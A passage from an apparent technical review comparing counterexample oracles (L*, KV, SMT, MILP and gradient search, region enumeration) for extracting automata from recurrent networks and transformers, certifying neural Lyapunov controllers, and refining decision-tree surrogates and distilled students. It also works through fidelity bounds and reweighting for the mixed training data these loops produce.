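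For the competition, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compared L* with Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, KV. They describe L* as exploring the network's behaviour broadly and KV as exploring it in depth. KV needs n rounds to build an automaton with n states. L* usually needs fewer rounds and depends less on testing, because it finds more states through its own membership queries.

The advantage of L* over KV depends on the language. On balanced parentheses, L* gains only one state per counterexample, so it has almost no advantage. Weiss and colleagues also trained a network on words that must contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere between them. For that language, L* reached a seven-state automaton after two counterexamples, one of which they had supplied, while KV would have needed seven rounds.

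L* is therefore the better match for an oracle whose calls take a lot of computation, such as a large conformance test. KV is useful when no finite automaton can match the network, because it builds the surrogate in small steps, and Muškardin and colleagues note that this lets them stop early. An analyst can then stop while the automaton is still small enough to read.

The way a learner processes each counterexample also affects how many runs of the system it needs. Muškardin tested three processing rules while learning models of systems with random behaviour, such as network protocols. The number of runs depended on the rule, but the final models were accurate under all three. He also sorted the test words by length to find the shortest counterexamples first. These systems were not neural networks, but the results agree with the earlier suggestion that some of the damage from long counterexamples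 comes from the learner, not the oracle.

### Sampling trees to extract a grammar from a transformer

State abstraction needs a hidden state that the network updates after every symbol. A transformer has no such state because it processes the whole word at once. Da Silva and Yovine faced this problem with VPL*, a method that extracts grammars for nested brackets from recurrent networks. Its oracle uses A*, a guided search over the hidden states, so they replaced A* with random sampling, which needs only the network's accept or reject decisions.

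VPL* works with trees in which each opening bracket has two branches, one for the text it encloses and one that begins with its closing bracket. The learner sometimes queries malformed trees, such as one with an unmatched opening bracket. Under the original query rule, VPL* labels all of these "reject" without running the network.

That rule is harmless if the network rejects every unbalanced word. To test this, da Silva and Yovine wrote a revised rule that runs the network whenever a tree's symbols form an unbalanced word. They compared the two rules using the same type of sampling oracle. The table shows the size of the tree automaton under each rule, and how many queries about unbalanced words the target accepted.

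| Target | States, original rule | States, revised rule | Accepted queries, original rule | Accepted queries, revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every word | 2 | 21 | 684 | 33,478 |
| Accepts balanced words, with or without one extra ")" in front | 2 | 12 | 134 | 1,777 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | 2 | 53 | 33 | 9,535 |

The two rules gave identical results on 15 further targets that reject every unbalanced word. All 24,228 queries about unbalanced words were rejected.

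The jump from 2 to 53 states reflects the change in query rule, not the strength of the oracle. The sampling oracle checks each automaton against the query rule's answers, so under the original rule it compares the automaton with a version of the transformer that rejects every unbalanced word. This effectively removes unbalanced words from the refinement loop's input domain, and more samples would not have exposed the problem.

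The two-state result is accurate on the smaller domain of balanced words, but it is uninformative because it accepts all of them. It corresponds to the standard grammar of balanced brackets, so a reader who took that grammar as a description of the transformer would wrongly conclude that the transformer can tell balanced words from unbalanced ones. The transformer had accepted thousands of queries with too many opening or closing brackets.

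The 53-state automaton records this behaviour but is much harder to read. Converting it into a grammar gave 259 rules, most of them unreachable or duplicated. That grammar agreed with the two-rule one on the balanced words that da Silva and Yovine sampled. A short list of unbalanced words that the transformer accepts may be more useful to a human reader than either grammar.

The evidence comes from a single transformer. A second one, which reads only from left to right, rejected every non-empty word in the sample, so both rules produced an automaton with one state. For the first transformer, da Silva and Yovine used loose settings, ε = δ = 0.05, to save computation. Their schedule then requires only 74 trees for the first query, and an automaton that is wrong on up to 5% of trees can pass. They did not run A* and sampling on the same recurrent network, so these experiments don't show whether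 switching to sampling loses counterexamples.

### When more counterexamples only add states

On balanced parentheses, the stronger oracle produced a clearly better surrogate. Agreement rose by up to 13 percentage points, and an automaton with ten states is still readable. Three other extractions by Weiss and colleagues had different results.

The first comparison used the network trained on the digits 1 to 5. L* proposed the seven-state automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. This automaton agreed with the network on all 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words, because the network had labelled them all correctly. State abstraction kept searching, and 85 seconds later it found that the network accepts "aca11", which lacks the digits 2 to 5. At the 400-second time limit, the automaton had 118 states and still agreed with the network on all the training words.

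The 118-state automaton showed no measurable improvement on random words either. It agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of the random words that Weiss and colleagues tried at each length. But they had selected networks that labelled at least 99.9% of random words correctly at lengths up to 28, so the seven-state automaton was about as good at those lengths. The larger automaton was more exact, because "aca11" is a real disagreement, but it had 17 times as many states.

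A network trained on simple JSON lists gave a similar result. After 3.8 seconds, L* had an automaton for such lists whose one flaw was that it accepted lists with the last item missing. After 400 seconds, the automaton had 441 states and matched the network on every training word and every random word tested.

On the email network, finding more counterexamples did not produce an accurate automaton. In 400 seconds, the random sampler found no counterexamples beyond the supplied address, "0@m.com". State abstraction found seven more, each within about eight seconds. Three of them, including "25.net", were invalid addresses that the network accepted. But the 134-state automaton it produced after 178 seconds did little better than guessing on the training words, half of which were valid addresses.

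L* can fail in this way because, unlike a method that fits a size-limited tree, it adds states until the automaton matches every answer so far. Most of those answers are about words generated from its own table. If the network behaves irregularly on those words, the automaton can grow very large without capturing much of the network's behavior on typical inputs. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could have represented the email network.

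A faster oracle would not have made such extractions succeed either. In the extended paper, Weiss and colleagues ran L* with state abstraction on 40 networks that had learned their languages imperfectly, with time limits from 50 to 1,000 seconds. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but updating the automaton once could take more than five minutes under the longest limit. Longer time limits improved accuracy only slightly.

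An analyst can guard against this growth by saving every automaton that L* proposes and measuring the fidelity of each on fresh words from D. The best surrogate is then the smallest automaton with acceptable fidelity, even if the oracle has already refuted it. Later counterexamples can go into a separate list of exceptions. For the network trained on the digits 1 to 5, the analyst would keep the seven-state automaton and list words such as "aca11" as exceptions.

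## Oracle comparisons in learning controllers and stability certificates

Control engineers also use counterexample loops. They train a controller, which steers a machine such as a drone, together with a Lyapunov function, which proves that the controller works. These loops do not refine surrogates, because there is no target network to imitate. In this section, a counterexample is a state of the machine that violates the conditions of the proof, and the oracle searches for such states. These loops are relevant because researchers have used SMT solvers, MILP solvers and gradient search as the oracle in the same kind of loop, sometimes for the same machine.

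### What the oracle looks for

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. It must be zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every trajectory, as the energy of a ball falls while it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If these conditions hold throughout a region that the machine can't leave, every trajectory that starts there ends at the goal. The certified region is the set of starting states for which a proof of this exists.

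When time advances in steps, the falling condition is

F(x) = V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x) ≤ 0

where x′ is the state that follows x under the controller, and κ > 0 sets how fast V has to fall. Suppose the controller shrinks a two-dimensional state by 10% per step, so x′ = 0.9x, and V(x) = x₁² + x₂². Then V(x′) = 0.81V(x). With κ = 0.1, F(x) = −0.09V(x), so the condition holds everywhere. In general the oracle searches for a state where F is positive, and the learner then adjusts the weights of the controller and of V to remove the violation.

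Counterexamples in these loops have no labels. In a surrogate loop, the target network determines the correct output at each counterexample, but here the learner may respond by changing the certificate V, the controller or both.

### A solver in every round

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, ran the SMT solver dReal in every round. They started the controller from a standard linear design and V from random weights, and trained both on 500 or 1,000 states plus the counterexamples. The loop ended when dReal proved that no violation existed outside a tiny ball around the goal. (V and its rate of change both approach zero at the goal, which causes numerical trouble there.)

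| System | State variables | Learning time | Solver time | Solver's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 3% |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 7% |

The paper gives no unit for these times, which are presumably seconds. The solver used at most 7% of the total time, so even an instantaneous oracle would have saved no more than that unless its counterexamples also shortened the training.

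For the pendulum, the proof covers all states within a distance of 6 from the goal. The polynomial method used for comparison certified an ellipse only 1.75 across at its widest. The proofs for the two larger systems are weaker because Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

### The worst violation in every round

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, replaced dReal with a MILP solver that returns the state with the largest violation. This required ReLU-type networks for the controller, the Lyapunov function V and the model of the controlled system. They also kept other violating states that the solver found while branching.

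They tried two ways of learning from the solver's answers. The first adds the counterexamples to a growing training set. The second, min-max training, keeps no training set and reduces the largest violation directly. After the solver finishes, the binary variables stay fixed at their final values and the active constraints form a linear system, As = b. The largest violation is then

γ = cᵀA⁻¹b + d

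Since A, b, c and d depend on the networks' weights, the learner can differentiate γ with respect to the weights and take a small step that lowers it. The derivative is valid only if a small change in the weights doesn't alter which units are on at the worst state.

| Machine | State variables | Growing training set | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
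| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | Unfinished after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

These tests used fairly small regions. The two methods nearly tied on the six-variable quadrotor, but the first method's average leaves out two runs that hit a six-hour limit. Counting each of them as six hours would raise that average above 4,000 seconds.

Dai and colleagues suspect that the growing-set method overfits. A few hundred states can cover a two-dimensional space well, but not a twelve-dimensional one, so training may remove violations at the stored states while creating large ones between them. On the six-variable quadrotor, the training loss fell steadily with the min-max method but fluctuated sharply with the growing set. They call this explanation speculation and the comparison "not yet conclusive".

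Both methods used the MILP oracle, which returned the exact worst violation in every round, so the comparison isn't evidence for or against that oracle. Only one method finished on the largest machine, which suggests that a learner can make poor use of very good counterexamples.

Their proofs also apply to a neural-network model of each machine, not to the machine's actual equations. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, a more accurate model would have been too large for the solver. When they simulated the actual equations, V sometimes rose along a trajectory, but the quadrotor always reached the goal.

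### Gradient search in the loop and a proof at the end

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, removed the solver from the training loop. In each round they started from a batch of random states, used gradient search to increase the violation, and added the whole batch to the training set. They ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN only after training, and concluded that counterexamples that take little compute to find are enough to guide the learner.

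| Machine | State variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, controller sees only the angle | 4 | 94 s |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor, controller sees only lidar readings | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The results show that gradient search can produce networks that pass formal verification. But Yang and colleagues give no training times, so the paper doesn't show how much time gradient search saved.

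The final proof can also succeed even if gradient search missed some violations. The certified region is the set of states in a box where V(x) is below some level ρ, and finding the largest ρ that passes requires running the verifier several times. If a violation remains near the edge, lowering ρ can certify a smaller region instead of rejecting the controller.

Yang and colleagues changed more than the oracle. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then certified the largest level set that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues require V to fall only where V(x) < ρ, provided the next state stays in the box. In the example with x′ = 0.9x and a square box from −1 to 1, the old method certifies a disc of area 3.14 and the new one the whole square, of area 4. When they applied the new condition to pendulum and vehicle networks that an earlier MILP-based method had trained, the certified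 regions grew without retraining. They also penalized large weights to make verification easier and added a loss term to enlarge the region.

The six-variable quadrotor gives the best evidence on which change mattered. Under the old condition, gradient search kept finding violations throughout training, so attempting a proof was pointless. Under the new condition, the controller was certified. Gradient search was the oracle in both cases, so the improvement came from the new condition.

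Yet Dai and colleagues had proved the old condition for a two-dimensional quadrotor over almost the same box, after about a day of training with the MILP oracle. This is the strongest evidence for the solver in these papers, but it is still weak because they used a neural model of the drone and a neural V, whereas Yang and colleagues used the drone's exact equations and certified it with a quadratic V. None of the three papers reports runs that differ only in the oracle.

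The evidence is clearer on which verifier to use for the final proof. α,β-CROWN was faster than the MILP verifier on networks trained by the earlier MILP-based method, taking 129 seconds against 448 for a cart with a balancing pole and 217 seconds against 1,935 for a six-variable aircraft. The new condition may account for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues also found that the older code had skipped parts of the aircraft's region. After its developers fixed this, the older method could no longer finish training on that system.

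### Three generators that nobody raced

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe three ways to generate counterexamples with little compute. The first is gradient search. The second is a generative network that turns random numbers into candidate states. They train it to increase the violation, and it can then produce a new candidate in a single pass. The third is a particle swarm, in which each particle is a candidate state that keeps some of its previous velocity and moves toward both the best state it has visited and the best state any particle has visited. The swarm uses only the size of the violation, so it still works where the gradient vanishes.

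The paper doesn't compare its three oracles, which are gradient search, a swarm and a generative network. Two of its examples, a chaotic system with three state variables and a pendulum with two, use only gradient search. A magnetic levitation system with three state variables uses gradient search and the swarm together. No example uses the generative network, and the paper reports no running times or counterexample counts. dReal eventually certified all three systems, so gradient search was enough for the first two, but the results don't show whether the magnetic levitation system needed the swarm.

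Proofs tended to fail near the edge of the small ball excluded around the goal, so 30% of the gradient searches started close to that edge and the rest started across the whole domain. It is worth doing something similar in a surrogate loop by starting more searches near the splits of the tree, where its output jumps.

### A counterexample from every violating region

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against relying on counterexamples that take little compute to find. The tool trains V, a ReLU network, for a machine whose controller, if any, is already fixed. It works through the regions where V is linear.

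1. Start in one region and cross each of its faces into the neighbouring regions, until no new region turns up.
2. Check that V is positive at the corners of every region. A linear function reaches its lowest value at a corner, so no other points need testing.
3. Check that V falls inside each region. The slope of V is constant there, so only the machine's own equations are nonlinear. A local optimizer starts from the region's centre, and branch and bound takes over if it finds no violation.
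4. Return a counterexample from every region that fails, then use local optimization to move each falling-condition counterexample to the worst violation nearby.

Yarbrough and colleagues ran the tool and α,β-CROWN on the same candidate functions, taken from early and late in training. The table shows the two hardest of their five systems, a two-link robot arm and the Lorenz system. The Lorenz system has three equations and can behave chaotically, but it doesn't at the settings they used.

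| Candidate function | α,β-CROWN, first counterexample | Hyperlyve, first counterexample | Hyperlyve, full check | Counterexamples from the full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, early | 2.0 s | 2.4 s | 11.8 s | 221 |
| Lorenz system, late | 47.3 s | 2.7 s | 11.8 s | 1 |
| Two-link robot arm, early | 2.6 s | 2.4 s | 136.2 s | 545 |
| Two-link robot arm, late | 3,160 s | 13.2 s | 124.9 s | 1 |

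In early rounds, any method finds a violation in seconds. On the late robot-arm candidate, α,β-CROWN ran for 53 minutes. Yarbrough and colleagues had set it to try gradient search before its exact search, so gradient search almost certainly failed. The arm has only four state variables, which shows that a low input dimension doesn't guarantee that fast search will find the last violation. On the other three systems, α,β-CROWN needed at most about seven seconds, even late in training.

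Hyperlyve's 13-second find may not be due to exact search, because the paper doesn't report which component found the late violation. Hyperlyve's local optimizer also takes little compute, and it starts once from the centre of every region. If the optimizer found the violation, the enumeration helped mainly by choosing good starting points.

Counterexamples that take little compute to find have been enough to guide most of the training, but the robot arm example shows that a loop cannot always rely on them until the end. In that case, Yang and colleagues would have needed their final verifier, which might have certified only a smaller region.

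### One counterexample per round or many

Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a spread of counterexamples trains V better than one at a time. Running time is a good argument for this approach. In the early check of the Lorenz system, finding 221 counterexamples took 11.8 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds each, while a solver that stops at the first one took about 2 seconds to find it. Retraining after each counterexample would also require 221 rounds of training instead of one.

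But they didn't compare training the same network with all the counterexamples and with one per round, so the benefit for training is untested. Many of the 221 counterexamples might have disappeared after the learner repaired a few. The full check also becomes hard to justify late in the loop, when it takes two minutes on the robot arm to return a single state.

The enumerator adds coverage because it returns at least one state from every region that fails, whereas 1,000 gradient searches may all end at nearly identical states below one high peak. Gradient search also returns large batches, so the number of counterexamples is no reason to prefer an exact tool.

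A batch with many near-identical counterexamples could harm a tree surrogate by giving one small region too much weight in the fit. An analyst can avoid this by keeping only the worst counterexample, or a fixed number, from each leaf. The filtered batch would also change the fit more than a single new point does.

### Cheap search first, then a solver

Hu and colleagues combine the two kinds of oracle. In each round they run a fast search and retrain on whatever it finds. They run dReal only when the search finds nothing. If dReal returns a small box that may contain a violation, they sample states around it, keep those that violate the condition, and go back to training. The loop ends with a proof, as a solver-only loop does, but the early rounds rarely need the solver.

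The expected running time is easy to write down. Suppose N rounds contain a counterexample and the next one contains none. Let c be the time for a cheap search, r the time to retrain, and p the time for the final proof. In round i, let qᵢ be the probability that the cheap search misses, and sᵢ the time the solver needs to find a counterexample. Then

combined scheme: Σᵢ (c + r + qᵢsᵢ) + c + p

solver in every round: Σᵢ (r + sᵢ) + p

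The combined scheme saves time in any round where c < (1 − qᵢ)sᵢ. It makes 1 + Σᵢ qᵢ solver calls on average instead of N + 1.

For example, take 50 rounds with c = 1 second, r = 2, sᵢ = 60 and p = 600. If the fast search misses 10% of the time, the combined scheme takes about 1,050 seconds and the solver-only loop takes 3,700. If it misses 90% of the time, the combined scheme takes about 3,450 seconds, which is still slightly less, because each failed search wastes only c.

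This calculation assumes that both loops need the same number of rounds. If the counterexamples that are quicker to find improve the learner less, the combined loop will need more. With the 10% miss rate, it could run for 344 rounds in the time the solver-only loop took for 50.

As training proceeds, the fast search will usually become more likely to miss counterexamples, and the solver will usually take longer. Any counterexample the solver finds is one the fast search has just missed, so it makes a good extra starting point for the next few searches. Sampling around the box that dReal returns has a similar effect.

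Hu and colleagues also make the fast search slightly stricter than the basic Lyapunov conditions, counting a state as a counterexample unless it satisfies them by at least a small margin. An analyst refining a surrogate with numerical outputs could do the same. To prove that the gap stays below 0.1, the analyst could have the fast search look for gaps above 0.09, which would give the final proof some slack.

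### What carries over to surrogates

The combined scheme is the easiest to apply to surrogates, and it could save more time there than it did for controllers. Learning took at least 93% of the running time in Chang and colleagues' experiments, so a faster oracle could have saved little. Refitting a small decision tree, by contrast, takes a fraction of a second, so the oracle accounts for nearly all of the loop's running time.

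The success of gradient search alone is less likely to transfer to surrogate refinement. Yang and colleagues certified systems with at most eight state variables, whereas a loan record can easily have 30 features. They could also accept any of many pairs of controllers and Lyapunov functions, and their penalty on large weights steered training towards a pair that was easy to prove correct. In a surrogate loop, the target network is fixed. The analyst can simplify the surrogate tree, but the network may still contain a sharp spike that gradient search misses and that is hard for a verifier to handle.

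The learners also differ. A Lyapunov network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so one training step can reduce a violation and others nearby. Min-max training relies on this smoothness, so it could work for a logistic regression or a small neural surrogate, but an ordinary tree has no derivative with respect to its choice of splits.

The largest difference between controller learning and surrogate refinement is the goal. A controller loop passes only with zero violations, which it has a realistic chance of reaching. A surrogate tree with 20 leaves has almost no chance of matching the network everywhere, so if an analyst applied the combined scheme to the whole tree, the fast search would keep finding disagreements and the solver might never run.

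The analyst can fix this by working leaf by leaf, running the fast search in all 20 leaves and sending only the leaves where it found nothing to the solver. The solver will prove agreement in some of those leaves and find disagreements that the fast search missed in the others. The reader of the tree then has a list of branches that match the network exactly or within a stated tolerance, even though the tree as a whole fails.

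Hyperlyve's enumeration may also be useful for target networks with few inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues listed all 39,835 linear regions of a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLU units in 8 seconds on a 64-core processor. Where a region overlaps a leaf, the network is linear and the tree is constant, so a small linear program finds the largest gap between them. A tree with 20 leaves gives about 800,000 pairs of regions and leaves, most of which would not overlap. The regions depend only on the network, so the analyst could list them once and reuse the list after every refit of the tree.

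They did not try this on surrogates, and the number of regions can grow quickly. A network with eight inputs and 512 units had 6.4 million regions, which took 16 minutes to list. Listing the regions would still be practical for a network of that size, but checking every overlap in every round might not be.

None of these experiments measured fidelity, so they don't show which oracle would produce the surrogate that agrees with its network most often on ordinary inputs. The results are relevant to a surrogate's maximum deviation and to proofs of agreement, because a Lyapunov condition has to hold at every state, including those the machine rarely visits.

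## How the source of disagreements changes the surrogate

A small surrogate can't match its target network everywhere, so fitting counterexamples leaves it less capacity for ordinary inputs. A tree that uses a leaf for an improbable applicant has one fewer for common ones. The choice of oracle therefore affects which inputs the final surrogate gets right.

### Fitting a surrogate to a mixture

Suppose a share a of the training data comes from the oracle and the rest comes from D. Let Q be the distribution of the oracle's points, averaged over all rounds. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on a fraction e_D of inputs from D and a fraction e_Q of inputs from Q, its disagreement rate on the mixture is

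m = (1 − a) × e_D + a × e_Q

Since e_Q can't be negative,

e_D ≤ m / (1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and m = 0.04, e_D can be as high as 0.08. An analyst who took m for the error on ordinary inputs would expect a fidelity of 96%, but the bound guarantees only 92%. The worst case occurs when the surrogate matches the network on all of the oracle's points and makes all its mistakes on ordinary inputs. With a = 0.9, the same m guarantees a fidelity of only 60%. (The analyst has to measure m on fresh points, because the error on the training points will usually be lower.)

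Refitting can make fidelity worse if the surrogate is too small to fit both kinds of input. Suppose the analyst can choose between two trees of the permitted size:

| | Error under D | Error under Q | Mixture error, a = 0.1 | Mixture error, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 3% | 30% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Tree B | 7% | 1% | 6.4% | 4% |

With a = 0.1, refitting picks tree A. With a = 0.5, it picks tree B, and fidelity falls from 97% to 93%. The switch happens at a = 0.12. A loop that starts with 1,000 ordinary records reaches that value after about 138 counterexamples.

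This loss is limited if refitting finds the tree with the lowest mixture error. The increase in e_D over the best tree for D is then at most a/(1 − a) times the decrease in e_Q. With a = 0.5, each percentage point of lost fidelity comes with a gain of at least one point of agreement on the oracle's inputs. Standard tree-fitting software doesn't guarantee the lowest mixture error, so the loss can exceed this limit.

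Random sampling also skews the mixture if the analyst keeps only the disagreements. When a surrogate disagrees with the network on 3% of inputs, all the counterexamples come from that 3%, and once 1,000 have been added, they make up half the training data. The simple fix is to draw fixed-size batches and add every input to the training data, including those on which the models agree. The network has already labelled these inputs, and adding them keeps the training data a sample from D.

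### Reweighting the counterexamples

For the other oracles, the standard correction is to weight each training point as in importance sampling:

w(x) = D(x) / ((1 − a) × D(x) + a × Q(x))

On average, the weighted error on the mixture then equals the error under D. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 ordinary records and 1,000 counterexamples. A region with probability 0.001 under D contains about one of the ordinary records and 100 of the counterexamples. Each of these 101 points gets a weight of about 0.02, so together they count as about two points out of 2,000, which matches the region's probability under D.

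The counterexamples are still useful after reweighting, because 101 labels describe the network's behaviour in that region much better than one does. But a small tree will use a leaf there only if that leaf wouldn't improve the fit more in a common region. A counterexample with zero probability under D gets zero weight, so it has no effect on the surrogate, however large the gap between the two models. Reweighting therefore protects fidelity by removing most of the influence that rare disagreements had on the fit, and it does little to reduce the maximum deviation.

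The formula also requires a density for Q, which a solver that returns single points doesn't supply. A rougher method is to scale the weights in each leaf so that their total matches the leaf's probability under D. Another is to fix the counterexamples' share of the total weight at, say, 10%, however many the loop collects. The bound is then m/0.9, and the counterexamples still have some influence.

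### Extra samples inside each leaf

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) builds this kind of weighting into how it constructs the tree. The method fits a smooth distribution P to the original data and grows a tree one split at a time. At each leaf, it draws new inputs from P restricted to that leaf, labels them with the target model and chooses the best split. A leaf with probability 0.001 under P gets as many new samples as a common one.

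The algorithm ranks possible splits by multiplying each leaf's Gini impurity, which measures how mixed its labels are, by the leaf's probability. Rare leaves therefore get low priority, even though they get plenty of samples. Gini impurity is 0.5 for two equally common labels and 0.095 for a 95:5 mix. A leaf with probability 0.01 and evenly mixed labels scores 0.005, while a leaf with probability 0.5 and a 95:5 mix scores 0.0475, so splitting the second leaf has the larger potential gain.

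Bastani and colleagues tested the trees on held-out original data, so their results measure fidelity under something close to D. Their trees beat CART, the standard tree-fitting algorithm, in all 12 comparisons. For three neural networks that classify medical data, their trees' F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were 0.956 against CART's 0.949, 0.997 against 0.964, and 0.842 against 0.820.

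CART had less labelled data, so its lower scores don't show that the location of the extra samples mattered. A comparison with "born-again" trees is more informative, because that older method also labels new inputs from P. It draws them from the whole distribution and discards those that miss the leaf, so the deeper leaves get few samples. Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity at every tree size tested on two benchmarks. They were also more stable. With 2,000 samples, two independently extracted trees shared 52% of their splits on average, against 22% for the born-again method.

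This method samples every part of a leaf, even where the tree is already correct, so it isn't a search for counterexamples. But it shows that an analyst can sample rare regions heavily without losing fidelity, provided the fit weights those regions correctly.

### Retraining on counterexamples from four samplers

The closest experiment to swapping oracles is an early test on a car detector. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) generated road scenes with a program that controls 14 properties, such as the background, the brightness and the positions of the cars. They trained the detector on 1,500 scenes, searched for scenes it got wrong, and retrained it with 750 of them. The labels were the cars' true positions rather than another network's outputs.

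They compared four ways of choosing scenes:

- uniform random sampling;
- a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws;
- cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly updates its sampling distribution;
- random sampling that requires a minimum distance between counterexamples.

The table shows precision (the share of detections that were correct) followed by recall (the share of cars detected). The mixed test set contains new counterexamples from all four samplers, and the last column uses only those from cross-entropy sampling.

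| Scenes added to the training data | Mixed test set | Cross-entropy test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.49 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred originals | 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.39 / 0.51 |
| Uniform random counterexamples | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.59 / 0.72 |
| Halton counterexamples | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.67 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
| Spaced random counterexamples | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.72 |

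All four sets of counterexamples helped more than ordinary augmentation. The differences between samplers were smaller, except that cross-entropy sampling barely improved recall on the mixed test set. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit with a similar retraining scheme, notes that active samplers efficiently produce counterexamples that resemble one another, while passive samplers produce more diverse sets. A narrow set of counterexamples could explain the small gain in recall. Halton sampling had the best precision on the mixed set, but it took 92 seconds to find each counterexample, compared with 30 for uniform sampling.

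Choosing scenes by the pattern of earlier errors used the data more efficiently than uniform sampling. Dreossi and colleagues recorded which car models, backgrounds and image settings occurred most often in the detector's mistakes, then sampled similar scenes. This gave 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for uniform sampling. Retraining on 250 of them gave the same precision (0.77) and recall (0.88) on the mixed set as retraining on 750 uniformly sampled counterexamples.

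These test sets contain only scenes that the original detector got wrong, so they don't measure the effect on ordinary scenes. A second experiment does, but only for uniform sampling. Precision on the original test set started at 0.985 and stayed between 0.983 and 0.997 over three rounds of retraining with different numbers of counterexamples. Recall rose slightly in every case. Counterexamples made up to a third of the training data in the first round.

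So adding counterexamples doesn't have to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. But the detector was a neural network with enough capacity to learn both kinds of scene, and the counterexamples came from the same generator as the training data. Neither condition holds for a 20-leaf tree refined with a solver that returns extreme applicants.

Even the detector lost some of its earlier gains. The best second-round model had a precision of 0.86 on counterexamples held out from the first round, while the third-round models scored between 0.71 and 0.84. An analyst should therefore retest the surrogate on old counterexamples after each refit, even if they are still in the training data.

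### Students that fail to match their teachers

In knowledge distillation, a student network is trained to imitate a teacher network, so the student is a kind of surrogate, though not one that people can read. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how adding training data affected the share of test images to which the student and teacher assigned the same label.

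On the easy task of classifying digits, more data brought a small student to over 99% agreement with a teacher of the same design. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger student also shared its teacher's design, but its agreement on the test set stayed below 80% even with 50,000 extra synthetic images. Adding those images raised agreement on the test set but lowered it to 95% on the training images.

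The kind of added data also mattered. With a group of five networks as the teacher, ordinary flips and crops gave 84.5% agreement on test images. Blending pairs of images, the best alternative, gave 86%. Adding random noise images or images from a different distribution made every measure worse than the baseline, which is the most direct evidence that unrealistic inputs can reduce fidelity.

Stanton and colleagues traced the damage to training. A lack of capacity alone can't explain it, since students with the same design as their teacher could have copied it exactly. A student started from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the training data. With 25% teacher weights or less, it settled on a clearly worse solution. A refinement loop can therefore stall because the fitting procedure can't use the counterexamples, even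 when a better surrogate of the same size exists. Greedy tree-fitting has a similar weakness, because it never revises an early split.

They also compared each student with another that had learned from a different teacher, a control that would suit any surrogate experiment. In many cases, the second student agreed with the first student's teacher nearly as often as the first student did. Most of the agreement in those cases came from all the models being good at the task.

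Two papers from 2025 support the main result. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that agreement between student and teacher never reached 100%, although higher agreement went with larger benefits from distillation on small datasets. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. A student's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its fidelity.

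### Adding points near the decision boundary

That limits what we can learn from the most relevant experiment on gradient search. *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) changed the source of the extra training images and measured only the student's accuracy. Its own method moves an image along the teacher's gradient until the image just crosses into another category. The student then learns the teacher's outputs on both that image and the ordinary training images.

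| Extra images | Student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 86.66% |
| Random noise added to training images | 86.73% |
| DeepFool, a standard gradient attack | 86.95% |
| FGSM, a one-step gradient attack | 87.06% |
| Images just across the teacher's boundary | 87.32% |

Each figure is the average of ten runs. Gradient-based images helped more than noise, but the figures span only 0.66 percentage points. The search targeted the teacher's boundary rather than disagreements with the student, although it started from the images on which the two models' output probabilities differed most. Starting from randomly chosen images instead gave 87.10%.

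Heo and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on the boundary images to zero by three quarters of the way through training, because the student did worse if they still had any weight at the end. The mixture bound suggests that this helps because the last stage of training then fits only ordinary images. In a refinement loop, an analyst could similarly choose the tree's splits with the counterexamples included and set the leaf labels from ordinary data alone.

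### Surrogates built to withstand a shift

The argument for fitting unlikely inputs is that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still describe the wrong rule. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two perfectly correlated features. The target model uses only the second feature and the surrogate uses only the first, so they agree on every input drawn from D but would stop agreeing if the correlation disappeared. Only an input that breaks the correlation can reveal the mistake, and such an input has zero probability under D.

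Their method fits the surrogate to the worst case within a set of shifts, each of which changes a few features by a limited amount. For a logistic regression, it uses the gradient and a linear program to find the worst shift. For a decision set, which is a list of if-then rules, it samples several shifts and uses the worst.

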